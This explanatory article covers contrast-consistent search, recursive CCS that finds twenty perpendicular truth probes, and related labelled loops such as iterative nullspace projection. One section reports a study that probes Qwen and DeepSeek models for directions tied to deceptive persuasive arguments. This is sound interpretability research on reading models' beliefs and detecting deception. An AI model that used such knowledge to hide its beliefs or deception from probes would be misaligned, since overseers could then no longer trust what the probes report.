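# Repeated label-free search for truth probes in language models: why perpendicular directions stay accurate

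## What is a label-free truth probe, and why does the number of them matter?

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a language model as it processes a statement and estimates the probability that the statement is true. Researchers usually train such a probe on statements that people have labeled true or false. A label-free truth probe is trained without these labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method for finding one, contrast-consistent search (CCS), and much later work builds on or criticizes it.

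Researchers search for truth probes without labels because a language model may hold better information than its output suggests. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained to win high ratings may make errors that the raters cannot catch. Writers in this field call the information inside the model its knowledge or beliefs, mostly without taking a position on whether a model believes things as people do. People can label only what they can check, and a probe trained on their labels may simply track human opinion. A search without labels avoids this problem, but many probes may meet its criteria, and there are then no labels for choosing between them.

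### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) uses UnifiedQA, a question-answering model whose activations have 1,024 numbers, and GPT-J, a general text predictor whose activations have 4,096.

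A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. In symbols, p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), where x is the activation, θ the list of weights, b the constant and σ the S-shaped sigmoid function. The activations that score exactly 0.5 form a flat boundary. The probe's direction is the unit vector w that points the same way as θ, perpendicular to that boundary. Scaling up θ and b by the same factor moves the other scores closer to 0 or 1 but doesn't change which side of 0.5 they fall on.

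CCS needs its inputs in contrast pairs. For example, the question "Are cats mammals?" becomes the pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is true, and whoever builds the pair does not have to know which. Any two mutually exclusive answers work, so a film review can end in "positive" in one half of the pair and "negative" in the other.

### From pairs to a probe

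CCS first runs the model on each half separately and keeps the activation at the last token. Burns and colleagues mostly took it from the last layer. The choice of layer matters a good deal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that early layers seem to capture surface features of the text. It also finds that truth directions are reliable mainly for factual recall, and much less reliable when the model has to compute an intermediate result.

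The two halves of a pair differ in truth, but they also differ in their last word, and the last word is much the easier difference to find. A probe that gave 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would look perfectly consistent and know nothing. So CCS normalises each half separately. It averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, which matters less.)

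An invented example with three-number activations shows the effect. The first number encodes the last word, the second encodes truth, and the third encodes the topic. The example also adds a second question, "Is 22+59=237?", whose correct answer is no.

| Text | Activation | Average of its half | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (3, 1, 2) | (3, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes | (3, −1, 0) | (3, 0, 1) | (0, −1, −1) |
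| Are cats mammals? No | (−3, −1, 2) | (−3, 0, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |
| Is 22+59=237? No | (−3, 1, 0) | (−3, 0, 1) | (0, 1, −1) |

The subtraction removes the last word. Information about truth remains, but only because "Yes" is right for one question and wrong for the other. If "Yes" were always right, truth would be constant within each half and the subtraction would remove it too. The method therefore depends on a reasonable mix of answers, and Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets.

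Training then adjusts θ and b to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs, where p⁺ is the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" half and p⁻ the probability that it gives to the "No" half:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term, on the left, penalises a probe whose two probabilities do not add up to one. This rules out features that both halves share. In the table above, the topic is the same for both cat texts, so a probe on the third number would give both the same probability. A probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5 would still satisfy the consistency term. The confidence term, on the right, penalises such a probe, because the term is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. A probe that labels every text false would satisfy the confidence term alone.

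| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe that ignores its input can achieve a loss of 0.2 at best. If both probabilities equal p, the loss is (2p − 1)² + p², or 5p² − 4p + 1, which is lowest at p = 0.4. Roger found that trained probes sometimes do worse than this baseline on questions they had not seen. They were overconfident, often rating both halves true or both false. They were still accurate because the final answer depends only on whether the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ exceeds 0.5. For example, a probe that gives 0.99 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" has a loss of about 1.6, but its final answer is still yes.

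The confidence term does more than block the answer 0.5. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) dropped it and blocked that answer by fixing the length of θ and discarding directions in which the data do not vary at all. On five datasets where full CCS reached 87–100% accuracy, the consistency term alone reached only 58–74%. They suggest this is because, along a direction where activations barely vary, every probability is near 0.5, so every pair adds up to roughly one whatever the direction represents. The confidence term pushes the search towards directions with a large spread, where consistency is more informative.

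### The missing bit

The last two rows of the loss table have the same loss but opposite answers. Reversing the signs of a probe's direction and constant changes every probability p to 1 − p. The consistency term stays the same. The confidence term also stays the same when the two probabilities add up to one, but otherwise it shifts a little because the minimum favours low outputs. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) removed this shift by including 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ in the minimum. Neither version of the loss depends on which half is true, so CCS sorts statements into two groups without identifying the true one. Identifying it takes one bit of information, and the obvious source is a label.

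Burns and colleagues used their test labels to decide which group to call true. They scored both options and kept the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%. Roger applied the same rule to untrained probes with random directions. Their accuracy was already very high, though trained CCS probes did better.

In principle, the bit can come from logic instead. Suppose "cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" fall into different groups. One of them must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false sentence, and the group it falls into is the false one. Burns and colleagues described this trick but didn't use it. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used conjunctions to make CCS fully label-free in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*.

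In the now dated results from 2022, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The models tested, such as T5 and GPT-J, are tiny by present standards. In Schouten and Bloem's later results on Llama-2-7b, the accuracy of CCS varied widely, with 99% on statements about which country a city is in and 54% on a test of textual entailment. Burns has since worked with Wen, Ankner and colleagues on a different label-free approach, described in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, which is competitive with training on human labels for common misconceptions and for checking solutions to mathematics problems.

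### What else fits the loss

A probe with the wrong sign is easy to repair, but one that tracks something other than truth is harder to deal with. Farquhar and colleagues proved that many such probes can achieve the best possible loss. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" half and 0 for the "No" half when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it does not. The two outputs always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. The same construction works for any yes-no property of the questions. The proof does not restrict the probe's form, whereas a linear probe can express only what the activations make available to it, so experiments are needed to show whether the problem arises in practice.

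Farquhar and colleagues inserted a sentence into film reviews saying that Alice thinks the review is positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, even though her opinion is the same in both halves of a pair and the consistency term should exclude it. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how a shared feature can get through. A model may also represent combinations of features, such as whether the last word matches Alice's word. That combination flips between the two halves, and because it averages out over the dataset, normalising does not remove it.

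A search can also find a distracting feature that nobody added to the data on purpose. On COPA, a dataset of questions about everyday causes and effects, Schouten and Bloem found that the most contrast-consistent direction in Llama-2-7b tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The next direction, which a search that stopped at one would have missed, predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

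### Perpendicular directions and projecting out

To look for a further direction, a researcher has to stop the search from returning the one it already has. The usual way is to demand that the new direction be perpendicular to the old one, meaning that their dot product is zero. An equivalent way is to project the old direction out of the data, subtracting from every activation x its component along w:

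x′ = x − (w·x)w

If w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one, and x = (2, 1, 3), then the dot product w·x is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2w from x gives x′ = (2, 1, 3) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3). The dot product of w with x′ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The same happens to every activation, so a probe along w now gives every text the same score. The score from a perpendicular probe doesn't change. With v = (0.8, −0.6, 0), for example, the dot product is 1 both before and after. A three-dimensional space has room for only three mutually perpendicular directions, while the space of UnifiedQA's activations has room for 1,024.

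### Burns's hope

Collin Burns, the CCS paper's first author, accepted in December 2022 that a model might hold several truth-like features, meaning features with the same logical consistency as truth. A future model that knows more than people do might represent both what it takes to be true and what a human would say. But Burns expected such features to be few. It may often help a model to represent whether people would accept a statement, but it would rarely help to work out whether Bill Gates in particular would accept it, unless the prompt asked.

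If that is right, one can find a truth-like feature, then search for another that also has a low loss but is decorrelated with the first, and continue until the list is complete. The model's own beliefs should be somewhere on the list, and a few bits of information would be enough to identify them. Burns usually imagined one to three bits, and thought that even ten would make little difference. Those bits might not require labels. For example, on questions that no human can answer, a feature for "what a human would say" should give probabilities near 50%, while the feature for the model's own beliefs should be confident.

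Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Burns about the number of truth-like features. They argue that language models can represent many features, and that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps to predict text from the internet. In a poll among themselves, they put more than 95% on CCS being unlikely to help directly in carrying out alignment strategies. Their Alice experiment is weaker evidence on the number of features than on the method, because it puts the rival opinion into the prompt, while Burns's claim was about the features that a model computes consistently on ordinary questions without such a cue. On that claim, more recent work at least suggests that a single direction is too simple. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and that truth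 occupies a two-dimensional subspace in which one direction tracks negation.

A label-free search leaves a set of candidate probes, each a plausible reading of the model's beliefs. If the set is small, a few clues are enough to choose among them, but a very large set requires trusted answers, which are missing for questions that people cannot check. In 2023, Roger ran a version of the enumeration with perpendicular directions instead of decorrelated features and was still finding accurate probes in the twentieth round.

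## What happens when the search is repeated without the directions already found?

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger ran CCS twenty times in a row on the same activations, each time requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The idea came from Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, and Roger named the procedure recursive CCS. On UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%. Accuracy fell only slightly over the remaining rounds.

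### The loop

Recursive CCS keeps the ordinary CCS loss and adds one condition:

1. Prepare the normalised activations of all contrast pairs, as for ordinary CCS.
2. Train a CCS probe and record its direction, w₁.
3. Train a new probe with the same loss, on the condition that its direction is perpendicular to w₁. Record this direction as w₂.
4. Train another probe, perpendicular to both w₁ and w₂, and go on in the same way, adding each new direction to the list.
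5. Stop after twenty probes and measure the accuracy of each one against the labels.

Instead of imposing the condition in step 3, a programmer can project w₁ out of the activations and then train a probe with no condition at all. Projecting leaves the score of every perpendicular probe unchanged, so it takes none of them away. It doesn't add any new probes either. A probe trained on projected data may have a component along w, but this component has no effect on the score that the probe gives to a projected activation x′ = x − (w·x)w:

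θ·x′ = θ·x − (w·x)(θ·w) = (θ − (θ·w)w)·x

The weights in brackets are perpendicular to w, and they give the original activation the same score that θ gives the projected one. In the earlier example, with w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), x = (2, 1, 3) and x′ = (0.8, −0.6, 3), weights of (1, 1, 1) give x′ a score of 3.2. Subtracting their component along w leaves weights of (0.16, −0.12, 1), which also give x a score of 3.2.

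The same argument applies when several directions have already been found. Because they are perpendicular to each other, projecting out a second one doesn't bring the first one back, and the order makes no difference. *KODA* (2026), a paper on comparing vision-language models, proves the same equivalence for a different search that also extracts perpendicular directions one at a time. In practice, the two versions of recursive CCS may still end at slightly different probes, because training by small steps doesn't always reach the same minimum.

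Each round removes one dimension from the search. After twenty rounds, 1,004 of the 1,024 dimensions remain in UnifiedQA's activations and 4,076 of the 4,096 remain in GPT-J's, so Roger stopped the search after exploring only a small part of either space.

### The models, the questions and the accuracies

Roger used the 11-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA, a model trained specifically to answer questions. The activations came from the last layer of its encoder, the part that reads the input before the decoder writes the answer. GPT-J has no separate encoder and decoder, so Roger used the model's last layer. Both choices follow Burns and colleagues.

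For each model, Roger kept only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy at the last layer. This makes sense if the aim is to study how a search behaves when there is something to find. But it limits the experiment to questions on which a linear probe can easily detect truth, and it means the questions were chosen partly by using labels. Roger ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

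In the main run, Roger trained each probe on all of a model's remaining datasets together. He had already found that a single CCS probe for all the datasets was about as accurate as a separate probe for each. The combined training makes it harder to explain the later directions as quirks of one dataset, such as a phrase that happens to be common in positive film reviews. The directions could still reflect a quirk that the datasets share, since all of them are standard language-processing tests rewritten as questions with two possible answers.

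The drop from 92% to 91% on UnifiedQA is the effect of taking away the direction that ordinary CCS finds. If the model's information about truth lay only along that direction, the second probe should have been close to guessing. Instead it made about one more mistake per hundred questions. Roger concluded that at least twenty perpendicular directions are good candidates for the model's beliefs and that ordinary CCS finds just one of them. (Projecting out the mean-difference direction, which takes labels to compute, did bring accuracy down to about 50% in a single step.)

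On GPT-J, average accuracy also declined only slightly over the twenty rounds, but the result was less steady than on UnifiedQA. CCS had already been less accurate on GPT-J in the original tests by Burns and colleagues, averaging 61.7% compared with 82.1% on UnifiedQA. Those averages include some datasets that Roger's filter would have excluded.

The choice of layer may also have hurt the results on GPT-J. When Roger added a distracting phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer, the accuracy of ordinary CCS at GPT-J's last layer sometimes dropped sharply, while adding a full stop made no difference. Eight layers earlier, CCS was less affected by the distraction. Probes trained with labels did well even at the last layer, so the information was still there, and Roger could not explain why CCS failed to find it. Roger tentatively suggests that GPT-J builds up abstract information in its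 middle layers and, by the last layer, may have discarded whatever doesn't help predict the next token. This explanation doesn't apply to UnifiedQA's encoder, which passes its last layer on to the decoder. It would therefore be better to repeat the loop on GPT-J from a middle layer, which Roger recommends for CCS on GPT models in general.

### How much of the accuracy comes for free?

An accuracy of 91% looks less impressive when compared with that of untrained probes. Roger used random directions as probes, with every direction equally likely to be drawn, and they averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets.

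The accuracy comes partly from keeping whichever sign of each probe scores better on the test labels. A probe that is wrong on 75% of questions therefore counts as 75% accurate. A random direction is equally likely to have either sign, so without this rule the average accuracy over many random probes would be 50%, however much information each one carried.

Keeping the better of the two signs can't produce 75% accuracy on its own, though. With coin-flip answers to 400 questions, the expected accuracy under this rule would be about 52%. The rest of the random probes' accuracy has to come from the activations, where true and false answers must differ so much that even an arbitrary direction picks up some of the difference.

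*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) still reports CCS accuracy for the better of the two signs and the best layer, which is 67% on a set of mathematics problems and 63% on a test of common misconceptions. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose et al., 2025), a software package for this kind of research, avoids the sign ambiguity with Platt scaling, which fits a multiplier and a constant to the probe's score. In recursive CCS, the better-sign rule applies to each probe separately, so the twenty accuracies use up to twenty bits of information from the labels. That is very little compared with the hundreds of answers the probes get right, but it means that only the loop's search is label-free.

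Roger concluded that CCS beats random probes, though "not by a huge margin". Burns replied in a comment on the post that the margin is large even where random directions do best, because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error fivefold, from 25% to 5%. Burns also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, and recalled one narrow test in which their accuracy was close to chance.

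A second set of measurements bears out the doubt. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, tested random probes on five datasets with three models, one of them a smaller version of UnifiedQA. Their averages were as follows:

| Source of activations | Random probes | CCS | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 64% | 69% | 88% |
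| UnifiedQA, decoder | 63% | 83% | 91% |
| DeBERTa | 73% | 77% | 91% |
| GPT-Neo | 56% | 55% | 76% |

The averages combine datasets with very different accuracies. On the UnifiedQA encoder, random probes scored 79% on IMDB film reviews and 73% on Amazon product reviews, but only 52%, about chance, on sorting news articles by topic. CCS scored 92%, 94% and 53% on the same three datasets. Random probes therefore tend to do well on the datasets where CCS does well, and Roger's filter selects datasets of roughly this kind.

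Two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so twenty random probes on an easy dataset give twenty such directions with an average accuracy of around 75%, without any search. This random baseline already implies that many perpendicular directions carry some information about truth. The new finding from recursive CCS is that twenty perpendicular directions can be about as accurate as the best direction CCS finds. If 75% is also a fair baseline for the combined datasets, the second probe still makes almost two thirds fewer errors than a random probe.

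### Accurate probes with a poor loss

Roger's summary describes the twenty directions as "truth-like features" with low loss and high accuracy. The high accuracy is well supported, but the low loss is more doubtful, because even ordinary CCS probes sometimes have a higher loss on new questions than the 0.2 baseline, whether they were trained on one dataset or on all of them.

Such probes can still be accurate because the final answer depends only on whether p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Since the sigmoid always rises, Fry and colleagues point out, this comes down to

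θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) > 0

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the activations of the two halves. The constant b has dropped out, and the length of θ makes no difference either. So, once the sign is settled, accuracy depends only on the probe's direction, while the loss also depends on its length and constant.

Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" half a score of 5 and the "No" half a score of 3, before the sigmoid. The probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, and the loss is very high, about 1.8. If the constant were lower by 4, the scores would be 1 and −1, the probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, and the loss only 0.07, but the probe's answer would still be yes. Changing the constant can't always lower the loss this much, because a probe has one constant for all pairs and the midpoints of the pairs differ. But any direction can reach a loss of 0.2 if the weights shrink to zero and the constant makes every probability 0.4. A loss above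 0.2 on new questions therefore suggests that the weights are too large, and is weak evidence about the direction.

The weights grow too large through overfitting. Schouten and Bloem note that probe training sets can easily contain fewer examples than an activation has dimensions, so a probe can easily be confident and consistent on its training pairs by chance. Training normally includes a mild pull towards smaller weights. When Roger removed it, the loss on new questions became much worse and accuracy fell somewhat. Roger also redrew a histogram from the original CCS paper, which Burns and Ye had made from training questions. Their version shows UnifiedQA's answers to COPA, the dataset on causes and effects, split cleanly into confident yeses and noes. On test questions, a bump appears in the middle, from pairs whose two halves the probe rates as both true or both false.

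Burns agreed that the paper should have said that the histogram showed training data, but didn't think the distinction very important. CCS needs no labels, so a researcher who wants answers to particular questions can add those questions to the training data. Burns thought the method should be judged by whether it sorts them correctly. This is a good defence of CCS as a way of getting answers, but it is less useful for counting truth-like features, because a flexible enough probe can reach a low training loss along directions that have nothing to do with truth. Roger reported the accuracy of each of the twenty probes, but measured the test loss only for ordinary CCS. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the twenty directions are accurate than that they are truth-like by the standard of the loss.

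### Accurate directions that were already far apart

Roger's loop forces its directions apart, but Fry and colleagues found that many directions were quite different even without that constraint. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which for two unit vectors is the dot product. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

On average, CCS directions had a cosine similarity of 0.36 with directions trained on labels, 0.17 with the direction found by principal component analysis (PCA), and 0.02 with random directions. PCA here finds the direction along which the differences between the two halves vary most. CCS runs from different random starts were much more similar to each other, averaging 0.78. Roger also found that they usually arrived at roughly the same direction on datasets where CCS was accurate.

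These averages include datasets on which CCS failed, and there is no reason why a failed probe should resemble a good one. The review datasets are more informative, because all three methods were accurate on them:

| Activations and dataset | CCS accuracy | PCA accuracy | Accuracy with labels | Cosine of CCS with PCA | Cosine of CCS with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder, IMDB | 92.0% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 0.29 | 0.39 |
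| UnifiedQA encoder, Amazon | 94.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| DeBERTa, IMDB | 95.5% | 95.0% | 95.5% | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| DeBERTa, Amazon | 94.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 0.06 | 0.81 |

Without using labels, CCS and PCA found almost perpendicular directions on DeBERTa, about 87 degrees apart, with accuracies within a percentage point of each other. Roger saw a similar result in the second round of the loop, but didn't test DeBERTa. However, this comparison covers only two directions, and the task is judging whether reviews are favourable, which is quite different from judging factual truth.

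Schouten and Bloem later reported a result that seems at first to contradict Roger's. They took the first five principal components of the pair differences in Llama-2-7b, which are also perpendicular to each other, but usually only one of the five was accurate. On statements about which country a city is in, the accuracies at the answer token were 99%, 63%, 55%, 41% and 55%. On Amazon reviews they were 94%, 47%, 51%, 50% and 54%. The accurate component wasn't always the first, and at the full stop after statements that compare two numbers, it was the fourth, with 94%.

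The two results are compatible because PCA requires both that the directions be perpendicular and that the scores along them be uncorrelated over the dataset. Two probes that both answer nearly every question correctly have correlated scores, so once PCA has found one such direction, it can hardly find another. Roger's recursive CCS requires only perpendicular directions, so a new probe may agree with an old one on every question. In this respect, PCA is closer to the enumeration of decorrelated features that Burns had in mind. But because PCA excludes a second copy of the same answers by construction, finding only one accurate component is little evidence of how many accurate directions the activations contain.

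### Reruns and open tests

Nobody appears to have published a replication of recursive CCS between 2024 and 2026. Belrose and Roger co-wrote *CCS-Lib*, a package that would make a rerun fairly easy, but its paper reports no recursive run. New code would be useful anyway, because Roger worked from a modified copy of the original CCS code and warned that the published versions contained major bugs.

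The main limitation is that the models tested, GPT-J and UnifiedQA, were already modest in 2023, and the clearest result comes from UnifiedQA, which was specially trained to answer questions. Ordinary CCS still finds accurate probes in newer models. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), 70 of 100 CCS runs reached at least 90% accuracy on generic factual questions with no preceding conversation. After a long conversation, the same probes often did worse than chance on such questions, which can happen only if each probe keeps the sign it was given before the conversation. Nobody seems to have checked whether later probes from a recursive search would fail in the same conversations as the first. If some of them stayed accurate, that would be a reason to prefer them.

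It is also unclear from the first twenty rounds whether accuracy would stay near 90% for hundreds of rounds or drop soon after the twentieth. A longer run would be more informative if every round included a random baseline of untrained probes perpendicular to all the directions found so far. If the baseline accuracy stayed near 75%, the loop would have removed little of what makes true and false answers easy to separate. If it fell towards 50% while the trained probes stayed accurate, the search would be finding directions that are increasingly hard to find by chance.

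Roger's results also don't show how often the twenty probes agree. Burns objected that perpendicular probes may be functionally equivalent, in which case they would count as one candidate for most purposes. Fry and colleagues proposed comparing probes directly by counting how often two of them give the same answer on the same test pairs.

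## What did the same loop show when it was run with labels?

Three years before recursive CCS, *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used a loop that trained a linear classifier, projected out its direction and trained another. This method, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains its classifiers on labels, and its purpose is to delete information. For example, an employer may not want software that sorts job applications to consider gender, but the vectors that a neural network computes from an application often reveal it. INLP edits the vectors until no linear classifier can predict gender from them more accurately than always guessing the more common gender would. Later researchers used the same edit to test whether a model relies on a property, a technique known as amnesic probing.

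### How the labelled loop works

INLP starts from a set of vectors and a label for each, such as male or female.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels. Logistic regression will do, or a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a boundary with a wide margin on both sides.
2. Project the classifier's direction out of every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, project out its direction too, and go on in the same way.
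4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label.

The name comes from the second step. A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors whose dot product with its weights is zero, and the projection moves every vector into that set. The projection matrix is P = I − wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Recursive CCS uses the same operation.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the successive directions are perpendicular, although INLP doesn't impose this as a condition. Since a component along a removed direction no longer affects any score, the usual penalty on large weights shrinks it to zero. After n rounds the combined projection is

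P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − … − wₙwₙᵀ

and the vectors have lost at most n dimensions. This holds for a property with two values. If there are more, the classifier has a weight vector for each value, and a single round can remove several directions.

### Gender in word vectors and biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues first tried to remove gender from GloVe, a set of word vectors. They measured how far each word lies along the direction from "she" to "he", then took the 7,500 words furthest towards each end and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear SVM told the male words from the female words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%.

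The labels in this test came from a single direction, but removing that direction did not erase the property. Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten hand-picked directions, including the one between "she" and "he" and similar ones such as "mother" and "father", and a new classifier still reached 80.7% accuracy. Ten rounds of INLP brought accuracy down to 54.4%. Words at the male and female ends of the scale apparently differ in many other ways, and a classifier can use any of them.

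INLP protects only against linear classifiers. After the 35 rounds, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, though an SVM with a curved boundary did no better than chance. The edit did little other harm to the vectors. On one standard word-similarity test, their correlation with human judgments rose from 0.373 to 0.489.

A larger experiment used 393,423 short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. The task was to predict the profession without using gender. The gender gap in the table is the difference between how often the classifier correctly predicts men's and women's professions, combined over all professions as a root mean square.

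| Representation of the text | INLP classifiers | Profession accuracy before | After | Gender gap before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| FastText word vectors | 150 | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT, a language model | 300 | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

Ravfogel and colleagues write that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions. But they chose the number of classifiers behind the higher figures, and they trained each classifier on biographies of people in one randomly chosen profession. A direction that separates male nurses from female nurses may be useless for surgeons, so 300 rounds do not show that 300 directions each predict gender in general.

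The loop can also remove more than its target. In another experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues removed information about race from a classifier that judged whether tweets were happy or sad. When race and mood were unrelated in the data, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When speakers of African American English had written 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, it fell from 84% to 67%. Similarly, if the true answers in a dataset also tend to be the pleasant ones, a loop run with truth labels will return directions for pleasantness as directions for truth.

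### Leftovers or candidates?

If the second classifier is still accurate, a user of INLP concludes that the first removal left information behind and that more has to be removed. Roger, who used recursive CCS, took the same result to mean that the model has another direction that might represent its beliefs.

The counts from the two loops also aren't directly comparable. INLP runs until accuracy reaches chance, so its total includes late directions that are right perhaps 55% of the time, which are too inaccurate to be plausible readings of what a model believes. Roger's twenty probes all stayed fairly close to the accuracy of the first, at least on UnifiedQA. A labelled loop that takes 100 rounds to reach chance might contain twenty good candidates or only two, and telling which requires the accuracy of each round.

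INLP can also be used to collect directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* with Llama-3.3-70B, a far larger model than either of Roger's. Their statements covered definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They first ran the loop on all these domains together, and each of the first five perpendicular directions was accurate across them. Then they projected out four of these general directions and ran the loop again within one domain at a time. The new directions were still accurate in their own domain, but their accuracy dropped towards chance in the others.

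The first stage is the nearest labelled equivalent of Roger's main run, which also trained on several datasets together. It gives a similar result over fewer rounds. The second stage shows that loops that use a single dataset can mislead, because a direction can be perpendicular to all the general ones and highly accurate on, say, ethical statements, but of little use for anything else.

### Perpendicular probes on purpose

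An earlier method trained perpendicular truth probes in order to use several at once. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Truth Forest*, wanted to make LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully by adding truth directions to its activations while it writes. They worked with attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and trained a few probes for each head, one after another. The loss for each probe was

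classification error + λ Σ |θᵢ·θⱼ| + a penalty on large weights

The middle term adds up the sizes of the dot products between the probes. It pushes the probes towards being perpendicular, whereas INLP and recursive CCS force them to be.

The later probes were less accurate, so Chen and colleagues used only three per head, with weights of about 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. They also found that pushing the probes harder towards perpendicularity left fewer effective ones. This may be because a single head's activation has far fewer dimensions than a whole layer's, which leaves fewer alternative directions.

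Using several directions helped a little on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Scores were the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Unmodified LLaMA-7B scored 29.6%, an earlier method with one probe direction per head scored 34.1%, and perpendicular directions scored 36.7%. A separate change to the training data, cutting off each answer at a random point before recording the activation, scored 49.7% alone and 50.2% combined with the perpendicular directions. In a further test with one to six directions, three did best.

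The paper's most impressive result, a rise in true answers from 30.6% to 77.2%, came from a variant that uses a single direction per head, taken directly from the training examples, much like a mean difference. The version with perpendicular probes reached 55.0%.

Chen and colleagues also looked at which true answers the probes recognised. In the one head they examined, pairs of probes that were closer to perpendicular tended to overlap less in the answers they recognised, so they were probably not just copies of one another. However, later probes that are less accurate would also overlap less.

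### A hundred directions for deception

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, ran INLP on newer models and needed many more rounds. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, reduced each to two options, and had a model write a short persuasive argument for either the right option or the wrong one. The prompt allowed the model to put persuasiveness ahead of accuracy. They discarded arguments that did not follow the instructions, then trained logistic regression on the activation at the last token to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

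Boxo and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen 2.5 and two DeepSeek models that had been further trained to reason. Accuracy was close to chance for the models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for the larger Qwen models, and about 90% for DeepSeek 7B. They then ran INLP and counted about 20 deception directions in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B.

Larger models may yield more directions for reasons other than a richer representation of deception. Their activations have more dimensions, which gives the loop more directions to try, and their probes start from a higher accuracy, so they have further to fall before they reach chance. Boxo and colleagues expect the number of directions to keep growing with capability, but the paper reports no control for the number of dimensions and does not give the number of arguments in the probes' training data. With too few arguments,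 the probes would overfit. A fairer comparison would reduce all activations to the same number of dimensions, use equally many arguments for each model, and repeat the loop with shuffled labels to see how many rounds appear to succeed by accident.

The probes may also be detecting something other than deception. A model that argues for a wrong answer on request isn't deceiving the person who asked, and Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may not produce true deception. Arguments for wrong answers may also be vaguer or more strained than arguments for right ones, and a probe could detect that difference.

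A different labelled method gives a much smaller number of directions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions a classifier needs to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They used partial least squares, a relative of INLP that picks the directions along which activations vary most closely with the labels, and trained a probe on only the first few. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In all eleven models, the score peaked at two to eight directions and then declined. For GPT-2, it fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32.

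Cho and colleagues take the decline as a sign that correctness is not spread over many directions. A long INLP run is consistent with this, because INLP can also count redundant directions, which add nothing to the best classifier but can still beat chance after the others are removed. Neither the number of directions that improve the best classifier nor the number INLP counts is obviously the dimension of anything in the model.

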